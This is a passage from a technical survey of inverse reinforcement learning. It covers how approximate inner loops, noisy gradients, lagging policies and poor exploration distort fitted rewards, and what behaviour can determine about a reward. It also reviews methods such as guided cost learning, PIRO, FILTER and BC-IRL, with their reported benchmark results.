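Convexity only helps if the fit follows the true gradient, which requires the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. In a small MDP, soft value iteration can compute that policy. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot on which many IRL papers test their methods, has a state of 11 numbers. Dividing each number's range into just ten levels would give a hundred billion states, and soft value iteration would have to visit all of them for each of 1,000 time steps.

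In environments of this size, analysts replace soft value iteration with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error in a simulator. They usually stop it well before the policy is optimal. Four things can then go wrong:

- A policy that has trained too briefly biases the reward gradient.
- A limited number of sampled trajectories makes the gradient noisy.
- The reward keeps changing while the policy is still adapting to it.
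- The policy may never reach the states whose visits would correct the reward.

Each of these four problems can stall a fit or let it settle on the wrong reward, even if the exact loss has a single lowest point. If the reward model is a neural network, the loss is also non-convex in the network's weights, which is a separate problem. Restarting from other parameters, the usual remedy for a local minimum, removes none of the four.

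### Stopping the inner loop early

The gradient formula ignores the effect of the reward parameters θ on the policy, which is valid only if the policy is already optimal for the current reward. With a half-trained policy, the formula still gives a direction, but the fit stops when that policy matches the demonstrator, so the reward compensates for the missing training.

In the two-action example, suppose the inner loop starts from an even policy in every iteration and gets only halfway, so that the log-odds of Right reach θ/2 instead of θ. The gradient is zero when θ/2 = log 4, so θ ends at 2.77 instead of 1.39. The half-trained policy picks Right 80 per cent of the time, as the demonstrator does, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. But a policy trained to completion on this reward picks Right 94 per cent of the time.

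Keeping the policy from one iteration to the next, as Zhang and colleagues' single-loop algorithm does, removes this bias if the reward eventually settles, because the policy then has time to catch up. Another option is to make the planning problem small enough to solve. Xu, Gao and Hsu, in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, plan only K steps ahead and match short segments of behaviour instead of whole trajectories. They fit a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. At each time step of a simulated run, their algorithm

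1. samples many control sequences of length K from the current state,
2. gives the cheaper sequences exponentially more weight,
3. compares the weighted sequences with the K-step demonstration segments that begin at the same time step, and updates the cost, and
4. executes the first control of the weighted average and moves on.

On Hopper, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the demonstrator's return is about 3,222. With K = 5, the learned policy's return rises within a few iterations and then sticks at about 1,100. With K = 20, it reaches 3,072 and stabilises above 3,000 in fewer than a million simulator steps. With K = 100, it reaches 3,083 but takes more than ten million steps to stabilise above 3,000. The return sticks at K = 5 because the planner looks too few steps ahead, which a larger K fixes, though the plateau could be mistaken for a local minimum.

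Xu, Gao and Hsu tested the method on six control tasks. Without noise, it performs about as well as f-IRL on Hopper, Walker and Ant. On a driving task with images as input, it achieves 40 per cent of the demonstrator's return, compared with 9 per cent for f-IRL. Its lead over f-IRL grows when noise disturbs the controls (96 against 43 per cent on Hopper at the highest noise level), but the method models that noise explicitly, so the larger lead may not be due to the short horizon.

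Their theorem bounds the error that builds up over an episode of T steps. If the planned and demonstrated control sequences differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than ε at every step, the total variation distance between the two distributions of visited states is less than T√(ε/2). This bound grows linearly with T, whereas the worst-case error of BC grows with T². But total variation distance can't exceed 1, so for T = 1,000 the bound is informative only when ε is below two millionths.

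A short horizon also changes what the learned reward represents. Suppose the courier makes a detour of 30 junctions to reach a flat road. A planner that searches only 20 junctions ahead doesn't reach the flat road, so the fit can explain the detour only by giving the streets along it a high reward of their own. With this reward, the planner would still choose the detour if the flat road closed. Xu, Gao and Hsu acknowledge that local planning may tie the learned cost to the planner, and they leave open whether the cost transfers to other planners. Their method also doesn't limit how far the cost moves in one update, so the cost may still change too quickly for the policy to keep up.

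### When a shorter horizon helps for another reason

A shorter horizon can improve a fit even when the inner loop takes little compute to solve. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) tested two older algorithms, Ng and Russell's linear program and Ziebart's maximum entropy method, on four kinds of small grid world, the simplest of which has 100 squares and four goals. The demonstrator's discount factor was 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. For each of 20 lower discount factors, they fitted a reward to 80 per cent of the data and counted the wrong actions on the remaining 20 per cent. For both algorithms and every amount of data, the best discount factor was below the demonstrator's. The discount factor chosen on the held-out data did almost as well as one chosen with knowledge of the demonstrator's action in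 every state.

Their explanation is overfitting. With a longer horizon, the fit can produce more policies, so it is more likely to produce a wrong one when data is limited. The theorem's bound is the sum of two errors. The first comes from limited data and grows with the discount factor used in the fit. The second comes from using the wrong discount factor and shrinks as that factor approaches the true one. The bound is too loose to estimate the size of the total error, so it is useful only for showing how the error varies with the discount factor. For example, if the fit uses 0.9 and the true discount factor is 0.99, the second error alone is 90 times the largest possible reward, while the most any policy can lose is 100 times that reward.

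The argument about the number of policies is also weaker than it looks. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu's claim that only one policy is available at a discount factor of zero holds only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. If fitting can change which action that is, a reward of 1 for the desired action and 0 for the others makes any policy optimal at any discount factor. The experimental result doesn't depend on this argument, but it is limited because it counts matching actions. With plenty of data, the linear program made few errors even at very low discount factors, where it does little more than copy the recorded action in each state. This is close to BC, and such a reward would be of little use in a changed environment. The work also doesn't address noisy gradients or failed exploration, since neither arises on a grid this small.

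### Estimating the gradient from a few trajectories

Without a full sweep over the states, the policy's term in the gradient must be estimated from samples. If transitions are deterministic and β is 1, the soft-optimal policy follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Importance sampling can therefore estimate this term by drawing trajectories from another distribution and weighting each by exp(return) divided by its sampling probability. The estimate is poor when that distribution rarely produces the trajectories that the soft-optimal policy is likely to follow.

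Suppose there are 1,000 possible trajectories, one with a return of 10 and the rest with a return of zero. The soft-optimal policy gives the good trajectory a probability of 96 per cent. But 100 uniform samples miss it about nine times out of ten, and the estimated gradient then omits the trajectory the policy would usually follow. When the sample does include it, it gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. The estimate therefore jumps between these two cases from one iteration to the next, although the exact gradient is constant.

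*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), an early response to this problem, draws samples from a policy trained on the current cost, so that sampling moves towards trajectories that are probable under that cost. Earlier methods fitted the cost to a fixed set of samples. Each round of guided cost learning adds a few new trajectories to a pool of samples, updates the cost on the whole pool with importance weights, and then improves the policy. A limit on how much the policy can change in one round keeps it from overfitting to poor early estimates of the cost.

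With small batches, Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories. Without them, the loss often became unbounded, because the fit could keep lowering the cost of a demonstration without any sample to offset the effect on the loss. They also needed two regularisers, penalties that favour simpler costs. One penalises sudden changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory. Without it, the learned trajectories in simulated peg insertion failed to get the peg into the hole. The other is meant to make the cost fall steadily along each demonstration, although its formula as printed penalises only rises of more than one unit per step.

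The simulated tasks were navigating around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm. More samples generally didn't help the older methods, because the extra samples came from the same unsuitable distribution. The team then used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and people demonstrated the tasks by guiding its arm. The robot placed a dish in a rack in every trial, compared with none for relative entropy IRL, the better of the two older methods in simulation. It also poured almonds into a cup at new positions, and 84.7 per cent landed in the cup, compared with 10 per cent for relative entropy IRL.

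The 84.7 per cent is for a policy trained alongside the cost at the new position. When the team reused a finished cost to train a new policy, only 34 per cent of the almonds landed in the cup. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. That is sensible for robotics, but an analyst who wants to know the demonstrator's goal needs the cost. Adaptive sampling also can't help in places the policy has never been. To address this in the robot experiments, the team fitted the initial controller to the demonstrations.

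### A reward that moves while the policy learns

Keeping the policy between iterations removes the bias of repeated restarts but makes the policy lag behind the reward. In the two-action example, suppose the policy closes a tenth of the gap between its log-odds and θ in each iteration, while the reward takes steps of size 1 as before. Because the policy responds slowly, the gradient keeps raising θ, which reaches 2.27 after 14 updates, then falls back and settles at 1.39 after smaller swings. At the peak, the policy picks Right 79 per cent of the time, which almost matches the demonstrator. An analyst who stopped there would have a reward whose soft-optimal policy picks Right 91 per cent of the time.

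A smaller reward step avoids the overshoot, but in a large environment nobody knows in advance how small the step must be. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) set out to derive a limit on each reward change that guarantees steady improvement.

Chen and colleagues first consider changing the reward while the policy stays fixed. For the even policy in the two-action example, the min-max loss then appears to be the line 0.693 − 0.3θ, which touches the true loss at θ = 0 and keeps falling as θ increases. At θ = 5 the line is at −0.81, but the true loss is 1.01, because the best policy for the new reward does far better than the even one. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the line, equal to a constant C times the largest change in the reward of any state and action. They prove that the true loss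 never exceeds the line plus the penalty, so any step that lowers this sum below its current value must also lower the true loss. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, finitely many actions and exact policy optimisation after each reward step.

The guarantee is empty because no step can lower the sum. If no reward changes by more than ε, the difference between two policies' expected returns can change by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The penalty for that change is Cε, and C is larger than 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. The penalty therefore always exceeds the possible gain, so the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the gain is at most 200ε and the penalty is about a billion times ε. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and makes the updates too small. In a footnote,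 they mention that the current parameters may already be the best choice, but they treat this possibility as outside the paper's scope. A penalty that grew with the square of the change would allow small steps, since the gap between the line and the true loss also shrinks with the square of a small change.

The practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable number, which loses the guarantee but makes learning possible. It trains the policy for several rounds with soft actor-critic, then takes several gradient steps on the reward while penalising changes at sampled states and actions. The algorithm raises the penalty for the next update if the reward has changed much more than a target amount, and lowers it if the reward has changed much less.

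The main comparison is with ML-IRL, a single-loop method that alternates one policy step with one reward step. PIRO reduces to the same general procedure when it takes single steps and has no penalty. Each score is the average return over five runs, with one demonstration per task. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze.

| Task | BC | ML-IRL | PIRO | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
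| Ant | 1,632 | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 418 | 5,573 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Walker | 384 | 4,795 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 1,034 | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| Half-Cheetah | 221 | 11,873 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| AntMaze, medium | 1.1 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 26.9 |
| AntMaze, large | 1.1 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 11.5 |

PIRO beats ML-IRL on every task in the table, and its learning curves are steadier on most. But it takes more steps per iteration, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty. Comparisons with other methods depend heavily on the set-up. In this paper f-IRL scores 980 on Ant, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 4,854 with a demonstrator of the same strength.

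PIRO still stops its inner loop early, and Chen and colleagues note that the method depends on a stable policy optimiser. On the medium maze, it earns only about a third of the demonstrator's return. Limiting how much the reward changes can't help if the policy never gets far enough into the maze to collect the reward.

### States the policy never reaches

In a chain of 20 steps, an agent chooses between two actions at each step. One action leads to the next step and the other ends the episode without reward. The demonstrator always completes the chain. The reward has one parameter, θ, which the agent receives for completing the last step. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability completes the chain with probability 1/2²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average.

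This problem is easy with an exact inner loop. If β is 1, the soft-optimal policy completes the chain with probability exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1,048,575). The slope of the min-max loss at θ = 0 is almost −1, so θ increases quickly. With a step size of 1, the policy completes the chain in more than half its episodes after 15 iterations.

With a learner that samples 10,000 episodes per iteration instead of the exact inner loop, there is about a 1 per cent chance per iteration of completing the chain even once. In an iteration where the learner doesn't complete it, every return is zero, whether θ is 1 or 100, so the returns give no basis for preferring either action in any state. Because the demonstrator completes the chain and the policy doesn't, the outer loop keeps raising θ, but this does not improve the policy.

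This is a plateau rather than a local minimum. Raising θ always lowers the exact loss, but it doesn't change the rewards the policy receives in its episodes. The plateau appears when the reward that explains the behaviour comes late, after many chances to go wrong. If every step had its own reward, the policy would get the first step right in half its episodes, learn it and move on to the second. A policy cloned from the demonstrations could avoid the plateau by starting near the demonstrated path.

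Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. Their environment is a tree in which every action leads to a separate branch and the demonstrator always takes the leftmost one. The reward model can put a reward of 1 on any single leaf. Standard IRL may need a number of environment steps proportional to |A|ᵀ to find a policy within half of the best possible return, where |A| is the number of actions and T the horizon. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of tree to point out that much of this search is unnecessary. The fitted model can put the reward on a random leaf that the demonstrator never visited, and the learner then has to search the whole tree for it. To imitate the demonstrator, the learner only needs to compete with policies that visit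 states similar to the demonstrator's.

### Starting from the demonstrator's states

The demonstrations show which states a good policy passes through, so Swamy and colleagues start the learner's episodes in those states instead of always at the beginning. In the chain, an even policy that starts from a randomly chosen step of the demonstration completes the chain in about one episode in 20. The last step is the easiest to learn, because a single correct action earns the reward. Once the policy has learned it, episodes that start one step earlier succeed more often, and the policy learns the earlier steps in turn, back to the first.

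One of their algorithms does this explicitly by training a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last. Another trains a single policy from randomly chosen demonstration states. The number of environment steps per iteration is then polynomial in the horizon instead of exponential.

The drawback is that the policy gets less practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and the policy has a 1 per cent chance of a wrong first move, after which it loses one point at every remaining step. The expected loss is about 10 points, but only one training episode in 1,000 starts in the first state, so the measured error is tiny. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the horizon, as it does for behavioural cloning. In practice it can be much smaller because the learner, unlike behavioural cloning, sees where its actions lead and can allow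 for its own later mistakes.

Swamy and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two kinds of start in an algorithm called FILTER. They gave it 25 demonstrations per task and compared it with an improved version of GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy against a network trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. FILTER found good policies significantly faster on four of five tasks. On the walking tasks, starting half of the episodes in demonstration states worked better than starting all of them there. Starting every episode in a demonstration state worked better in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

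The method needs a simulator that can start in any chosen state, which a physical robot can't usually do. Its guarantee also covers only imitation. Swamy and colleagues show that the final policy will be good if the learner does as well as the demonstrator under each reward, even if it doesn't find the best policy. The min-max loss, however, compares the demonstrator with the best policy. If the reward is too high somewhere far from the demonstrations, a learner that stays near them may never go there, and the error then stays in the reward.

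Results with FILTER have also varied. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it scored below 300 on all five walking and running tasks, including −376 on Ant. They used a different simulator and one demonstration instead of 25, and either could explain part of the difference. They suggest adding resets to PIRO to make its policy training more efficient.

Where resets are impossible, the analyst can put the recorded transitions into the learner's replay buffer, the store of past experience from which it trains. In the chain, the buffer then contains the completed last step with its reward, so the value estimates can carry that reward back to the start even if the policy has never reached the end by luck. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this sped up training on four MuJoCo tasks. The learner reached 90 per cent of the demonstrator's return after 140 to 299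 iterations of 5,000 steps each, or 0.7 to 1.5 million steps. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also has the learner use the demonstrator's next action when it estimates the value of a recorded state, because the learner's own action may still be poor. Neither method limits how fast the reward changes, so the policy can still lag behind it.

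## Rewards at states the demonstrations never visit

Even if the loss is convex, the inner loop is exact and the fit reaches the lowest possible loss, the fitted reward can be wrong at states the demonstrator never visited, because the loss barely constrains the reward there. Restarting the fit can help with a local minimum, but it doesn't help here, because the parameters with the lowest loss may themselves be wrong.

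### What the gradient does in each cell

In one example, an agent starts in column 1 of row C on a grid with five rows, A to E, and three columns. Each move takes the agent one column to the right and either keeps it in its row or shifts it one row up or down. Every cell has its own reward, initially zero, and β is 1, so the first policy picks each of the three moves with probability 1/3. Every demonstration goes straight along row C.

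The table gives the demonstrations' visitation frequency minus the policy's. The first update moves each reward in the direction of this difference. A dash marks a cell the agent can't reach.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | −0.11 |
| B | – | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| C | 0 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| D | – | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| E | – | – | −0.11 |

The update raises the reward in cells that the demonstrations visit more often than the policy does, such as C2 and C3. It lowers the reward in cells that only the policy visits, whether or not the demonstrator likes them. For example, the demonstrator may like A3 but avoid it because the only way there passes through B2, which they dislike. The update then lowers the reward in both cells. A cell may also be missing because there are too few demonstrations. A demonstrator who follows row C in 90 per cent of runs has about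 a 35 per cent chance of doing so in all of the first ten.

The final reward in A3 is its initial value minus the step size times the sum of the policy's visitation frequencies there over all iterations. Once the policy keeps mostly to row C, it rarely visits A3 and the reward there almost stops changing, so the final reward depends on how often the early policies passed through A3.

In the six cells marked with a dash, neither the demonstrations nor the policy contributes to the gradient. If each cell has its own reward, the rewards in these cells never change from their initial values. When the inner loop learns from sampled episodes, the same is true of any reachable cell that no sampled episode visits. A neural network's output for such cells can change, but only as a side effect of updates for other cells.

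### Two rewards that fit equally well

We can see how much the side effects matter by replacing the separate rewards with a model that has a single weight w. One such model gives a reward of w to every cell in row C and zero to all others. Another subtracts w from a cell's reward for each row it is away from row C. With w = 5, the soft-optimal policy follows row C in 97.4 per cent of runs under either model. As w grows, both losses approach zero, the lowest possible value, so no optimiser could use the loss to choose between them.

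The two models give different rewards in the rest of the grid. In A2, which the agent can't reach, the bonus model gives a reward of 0 and the distance model gives −10. On a much taller grid, a learner that started far from row C would get a reward of 0 under the bonus model until it reached the row by chance. Under the distance model, every step towards the row would increase its reward. If C3 closed, the bonus model would give the other four cells of column 3 equal rewards, while the distance model would still give B3 and D3 the highest. With a neural network, the architecture, initial weights and training procedure determine which kind of extrapolation results.

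econirl's *Gridworld navigation*, a documentation page for a package of reward estimators, describes a simulation of this kind. On an 8 × 8 grid, 500 simulated agents all start in the same corner and walk towards a goal in the opposite one. The score is the total variation distance between the estimated and true choice probabilities. A maximum causal entropy fit with a neural reward converged in all three runs, but its error was 0.40. NFXP, an econometric method that solves the planning problem for each candidate set of weights, had an error of only 0.0004 with the three features that make up the true reward. Thin data was therefore enough when the model had the right features.

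Even with the right features, a maximum causal entropy fit with a linear reward had an error of 0.36 and, by its own indicator, converged in none of the three runs. According to the documentation, this was due to drift along reward directions that behaviour can't identify. Its argument is that two of the features, a step penalty and the distance to the goal, cancel because they are the same for every action in a cell. But they cancel only from the immediate reward. Distance still affects the value of the next cell, so the agents' choices carry information about it.

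### What behaviour can determine

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove which changes to a reward leave soft-optimal behaviour as it was. Adding h to the reward preserves the distribution of trajectories if and only if h has the form

h(s, a) = ψ(s) − E[ ψ(s′) | s, a ] + n(s, a)

Here ψ is any function of the state and the time step that is zero after the last step, and n is zero everywhere the policy can reach. The two terms with ψ are potential shaping. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in places the policy never reaches.

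The shaping part was first a result in econometrics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of economic choice. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the version for soft-optimal policies. It follows from rearranging the equations that define such a policy:

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

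Unlimited demonstrations determine π at every state the demonstrator can reach. But V can be any function of the state, and each choice of V gives a different reward with the same soft-optimal policy. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, the likelihood is therefore flat as V varies. This flatness differs from a local minimum because changing V alone never lowers the loss.

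Suppose the courier can ride from the depot to a customer by the river or over the hill, each in two legs, and β is 1. The river legs have rewards of −2 and −1, and the hill legs −1 and −3. The river is better by 1 in total, so the courier takes it 73 per cent of the time. If we now give the river junction a potential of 5 and every other place zero, the reward falls by 5 on the leg into the junction and rises by 5 on the leg out of it. The total for the river is still −3, so the courier behaves as before.

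The two rewards separate when a new bridge makes the first river leg end at the customer's door:

| Reward | River legs | Hill legs | River chosen before the bridge | River chosen after the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2, −1 | −1, −3 | 73% | 88% |
| Shaped | −7, 4 | −1, −3 | 73% | 5% |

The unreached part could be an island that no street leads to. Its reward could be 50 or −50 and the courier would still choose the river 73 per cent of the time. If the city later rerouted the hill road over the island, the courier would go that way for nearly every delivery with a reward of 50 and for almost none with −50.

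*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that trajectories from an optimal demonstrator, who never makes mistakes, leave even more of the reward undetermined, because they also allow large changes to it in states that the demonstrator could reach but doesn't visit. An optimal courier would always take the river, and the river would remain at least as good as the hill if the second hill leg, whose true reward is −3, had any reward of −2 or less. A soft-optimal courier sometimes rides over the hill, and with enough records the frequency of those rides determines the difference in reward between the routes.

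Shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged in every state, so it does no harm if only the agent's starting state changes after the fit. In that case, only the rewards at unvisited states can do harm. If the dynamics change, shaping can be just as harmful as those rewards, as in the bridge example.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, studied rewards in new starting positions and with new goals. They argue that maximum entropy methods overfit to the demonstrations by placing high rewards along the demonstrated paths and low rewards elsewhere. Such a reward is good enough for imitation, but it gives a new policy little guidance away from those paths. Their alternative changes the outer loop so that it adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it acts like the demonstrator. Each iteration has three steps:

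1. Update the policy on the current reward, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. At the demonstrated states, measure the squared difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's.
3. Differentiate this error through the policy update to find how it depends on the reward parameters, and move them to reduce it.

BC-IRL uses behavioural cloning as an objective for updating only the reward, and trains the policy by reinforcement learning throughout. It doesn't initialise either one from a cloned policy.

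At states that only the policy visits, the maximum entropy gradient always lowers the reward, while BC-IRL may raise or lower it, depending on which change would bring the next policy closer to the demonstrator's actions. But the reward enters the policy update only at states the policy has visited, so BC-IRL has no direct gradient at states that neither the policy nor the demonstrations visit. There it relies on how the network generalises, as other methods do.

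The claim that the maximum entropy objective itself causes the overfitting is less convincing. If the inner loop were exact, the BC-IRL objective would be close to the likelihood loss, with squared error in place of log-probability. In a deterministic environment, the likelihood and min-max losses agree up to scale, so BC-IRL and maximum entropy IRL should favour similar rewards. BC-IRL's advantage may therefore come largely from its training procedure, which takes one policy step per reward step and differentiates through that policy step.

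### New starts and new goals

In the simplest test, a point moves on a plane towards a goal at the centre. Szot and colleagues gave each method four demonstrations, one from each corner, which form an X. BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a bowl around the goal, while the baselines' rewards followed the X. The baselines included adversarial IRL (AIRL), which learns a reward by training a network to distinguish the policy from the demonstrator. The team then froze each reward and trained a new policy on it for five million steps, from starting positions that didn't overlap with the original ones. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, averaged over three runs.

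| Method | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Only the AIRL and f-IRL rewards worked from the original starts but failed from the new ones, and AIRL's standard error of 0.78 is larger than its mean. Guided cost learning's reward failed from both sets of starts. The exact maximum entropy reward did almost as well from the new starts as from the original ones, so its result is poor evidence of overfitting. A policy trained on the AIRL reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million got to within 0.08 of the goal. The reward's peak was close to the goal, but the reward gave the learner too little guidance to find it quickly.

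Results from a version of the task with an obstacle further weaken the case against the maximum entropy objective. From new starts, BC-IRL scored 0.79 with a standard error of 0.65, and exact maximum entropy scored 0.83. That difference is far too small to support Szot and colleagues' claim that this is the same finding as before. Policies trained on a hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal were also better than those trained on the BC-IRL reward.

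The results on a simulated Fetch robot are stronger. Its seven-joint arm had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a goal in 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations had goals in a cube with 20 cm sides, and the tests drew goals from larger cubes. About 5 per cent of the largest cube lies inside the original. The table gives success rates over three runs for new policies trained on a frozen reward and old policies used without further training.

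| Side of the goal cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | BC-IRL policy | BC policy | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 86% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 56% | 58% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 35% | 37% |

When Szot and colleagues excluded the original region altogether, the result for the hardest setting was similar, with 78 per cent for the BC-IRL reward and 34 per cent for the AIRL reward. The comparison with BC is uneven, because a policy trained on a frozen reward gets a million steps of practice in the new setting and the cloned policy gets none. This doesn't affect the comparison with AIRL. In the largest cube, AIRL did no better with 100 demonstrations (38 per cent in this set of results) than with five (42 per cent), so extra demonstrations from the same small region evidently didn't improve its reward in the rest of the space.

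Continuing to train the old policy on the AIRL reward could make it perform worse. For goals just outside the original cube, further training lowered the AIRL policy's success rate from 74 to 5 per cent. With BC-IRL, further training raised the success rate from 87 to 100 per cent.

The last task used a single demonstration on TriFinger, a robot with three fingers and nine joints. BC-IRL ended about half as far from the goal as AIRL in all three tests with new starting positions (0.006 against 0.012). But the method has its own training difficulties. On the Fetch task, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the success rate during reward learning from 100 to 28 per cent. A variant that planned with a known model of the dynamics failed to learn a reward in the obstacle task. Szot and colleagues suspect that the planner got stuck in local minima.

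*TW-CRL* (2025) later ran a test on a maze task where all the demonstrations had the goal in one cell. When the goal could be in any cell, the average return of the proposed method fell from 253 to 221, while GAIL's fell from 159 to 55. But the goal also moved during training, so the methods could adapt to the new cells. The result is therefore about learning with narrow demonstrations and doesn't show that a finished reward transfers.

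### New dynamics

Potential shaping becomes a problem when the dynamics change. Demonstrations from a different environment can solve it, but more demonstrations from the old one can't. Records from after the bridge opened would show whether the courier takes the river 88 or 5 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under suitably different dynamics or discount factors determines the reward up to a constant. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this to finite sets of demonstrations. They show that two demonstrators with sufficiently different dynamics are enough for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, while the guarantee for one demonstrator covers only small changes.

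Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, either all from one environment or spread over ten with the same reward and different dynamics. They then tested each method on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The ten training environments differed from each other to a similar degree in one condition and to widely varying degrees in the other. The table gives the largest loss of soft return over the unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100.

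| Method | Training dynamics | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | one | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL | one | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| RIME, a robust imitation method | varied | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, taking each environment in turn | varied | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative | varied | 2.9 | 12.6 |

With demonstrations from one environment, IRL did worse than cloning. This undercuts one of the main arguments for IRL, that a learned reward, unlike a cloned policy, can adapt to a new environment. The demonstrator was exactly soft-optimal and the fit used the correct β, so a wrong model of the demonstrator doesn't explain the failure. When the environments differed evenly, RIME, which learns only a policy, also did well, so variety in the environments helped far more than learning a reward instead of a policy.

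Villin and colleagues' theorem separates the loss in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. The other, which doesn't shrink, comes from changes to the reward that would alter behaviour in the new environment but not in any training environment, such as the potential of 5 at the river junction.

After each demonstration, the most informative method in the table estimates which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and uses that environment for the next demonstration. In a set of 100 small mazes, it often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator in such a maze moves at random, which shows that the cells it can reach all have the same reward. This method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. All these environments had linear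 rewards and were small enough to list every state in a table, so the experiments don't show how well the approach works with neural networks.

Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, work with continuous control and simulated robots, and describe reward transfer as unreliable for unseen combinations of dynamics and goals. Their method learns separate representations of dynamics and goals so that it can recombine them. They report better transfer than earlier methods, but their method still needs limited supervision from the target setting.

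### Demonstrators who go elsewhere

If the dynamics can't be changed, a different demonstrator may visit new states. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider several imperfect demonstrators, and assume the analyst knows a limit on how far each one's return falls short of the best possible. They keep every reward consistent with all these limits, and prove a condition under which an additional demonstrator rules out some of the remaining rewards.

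Suppose the existing demonstrators have used 50 combinations of state and action. A reward of 1/50 on each of these and zero elsewhere makes all the demonstrators look optimal, although it may only reflect where they happened to go. A new demonstrator then spends 20 per cent of the time on other combinations and, under this reward, falls 0.2/50 = 0.004 short of the best return of 0.02. If the analyst knows that the new demonstrator's true shortfall is smaller than 0.004, the reward can't be right. The analyst couldn't rule it out without knowing how skilled the new demonstrator is, because the time spent on other combinations might have been a mistake.

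### Averaging the rewards that fit

An analyst with no further data still has to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the average, or centroid, of a bounded set of these rewards. Because expected return is linear in the reward, the best policy for the average reward also has the highest average return over the set. A uniform choice of rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some demonstrator policies over others in the original environment, so they choose the set to avoid this.

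Their estimate for a demonstrator who always takes the best action assigns a reward of 1 to the recorded action in each visited state and 0 to all others. In unvisited states, it assigns every action 1/A, where A is the number of actions, as if the demonstrator were equally likely to choose any of them. This value is a neutral guess that the demonstrations don't support over any other. For a soft-optimal demonstrator who can reach every state, the centroid is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, up to scale and a constant.

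Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a 10 × 10 grid. They take a demonstrator's policy from an ordinary grid and plan with the centroid in a grid where the arrow actions are reversed, so that "left" moves the agent right. The resulting policy repeats the recorded actions wherever possible. That would be right for a demonstrator who cared about the actions themselves, but may be wrong for one who was trying to reach a particular cell. The simulations don't score the policy against a true reward, so they show how the centroid extrapolates but not whether it extrapolates well.

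## Turning a cloned policy into an initial reward

A policy trained by BC can be used to initialise the inner loop's policy, the outer loop's reward, or both. Initialising only the policy is easier because it only requires copying the cloned network. But it often fails, because the learner then optimises the clone against an untrained reward and loses the clone's skill.

### A cloned policy with an untrained reward

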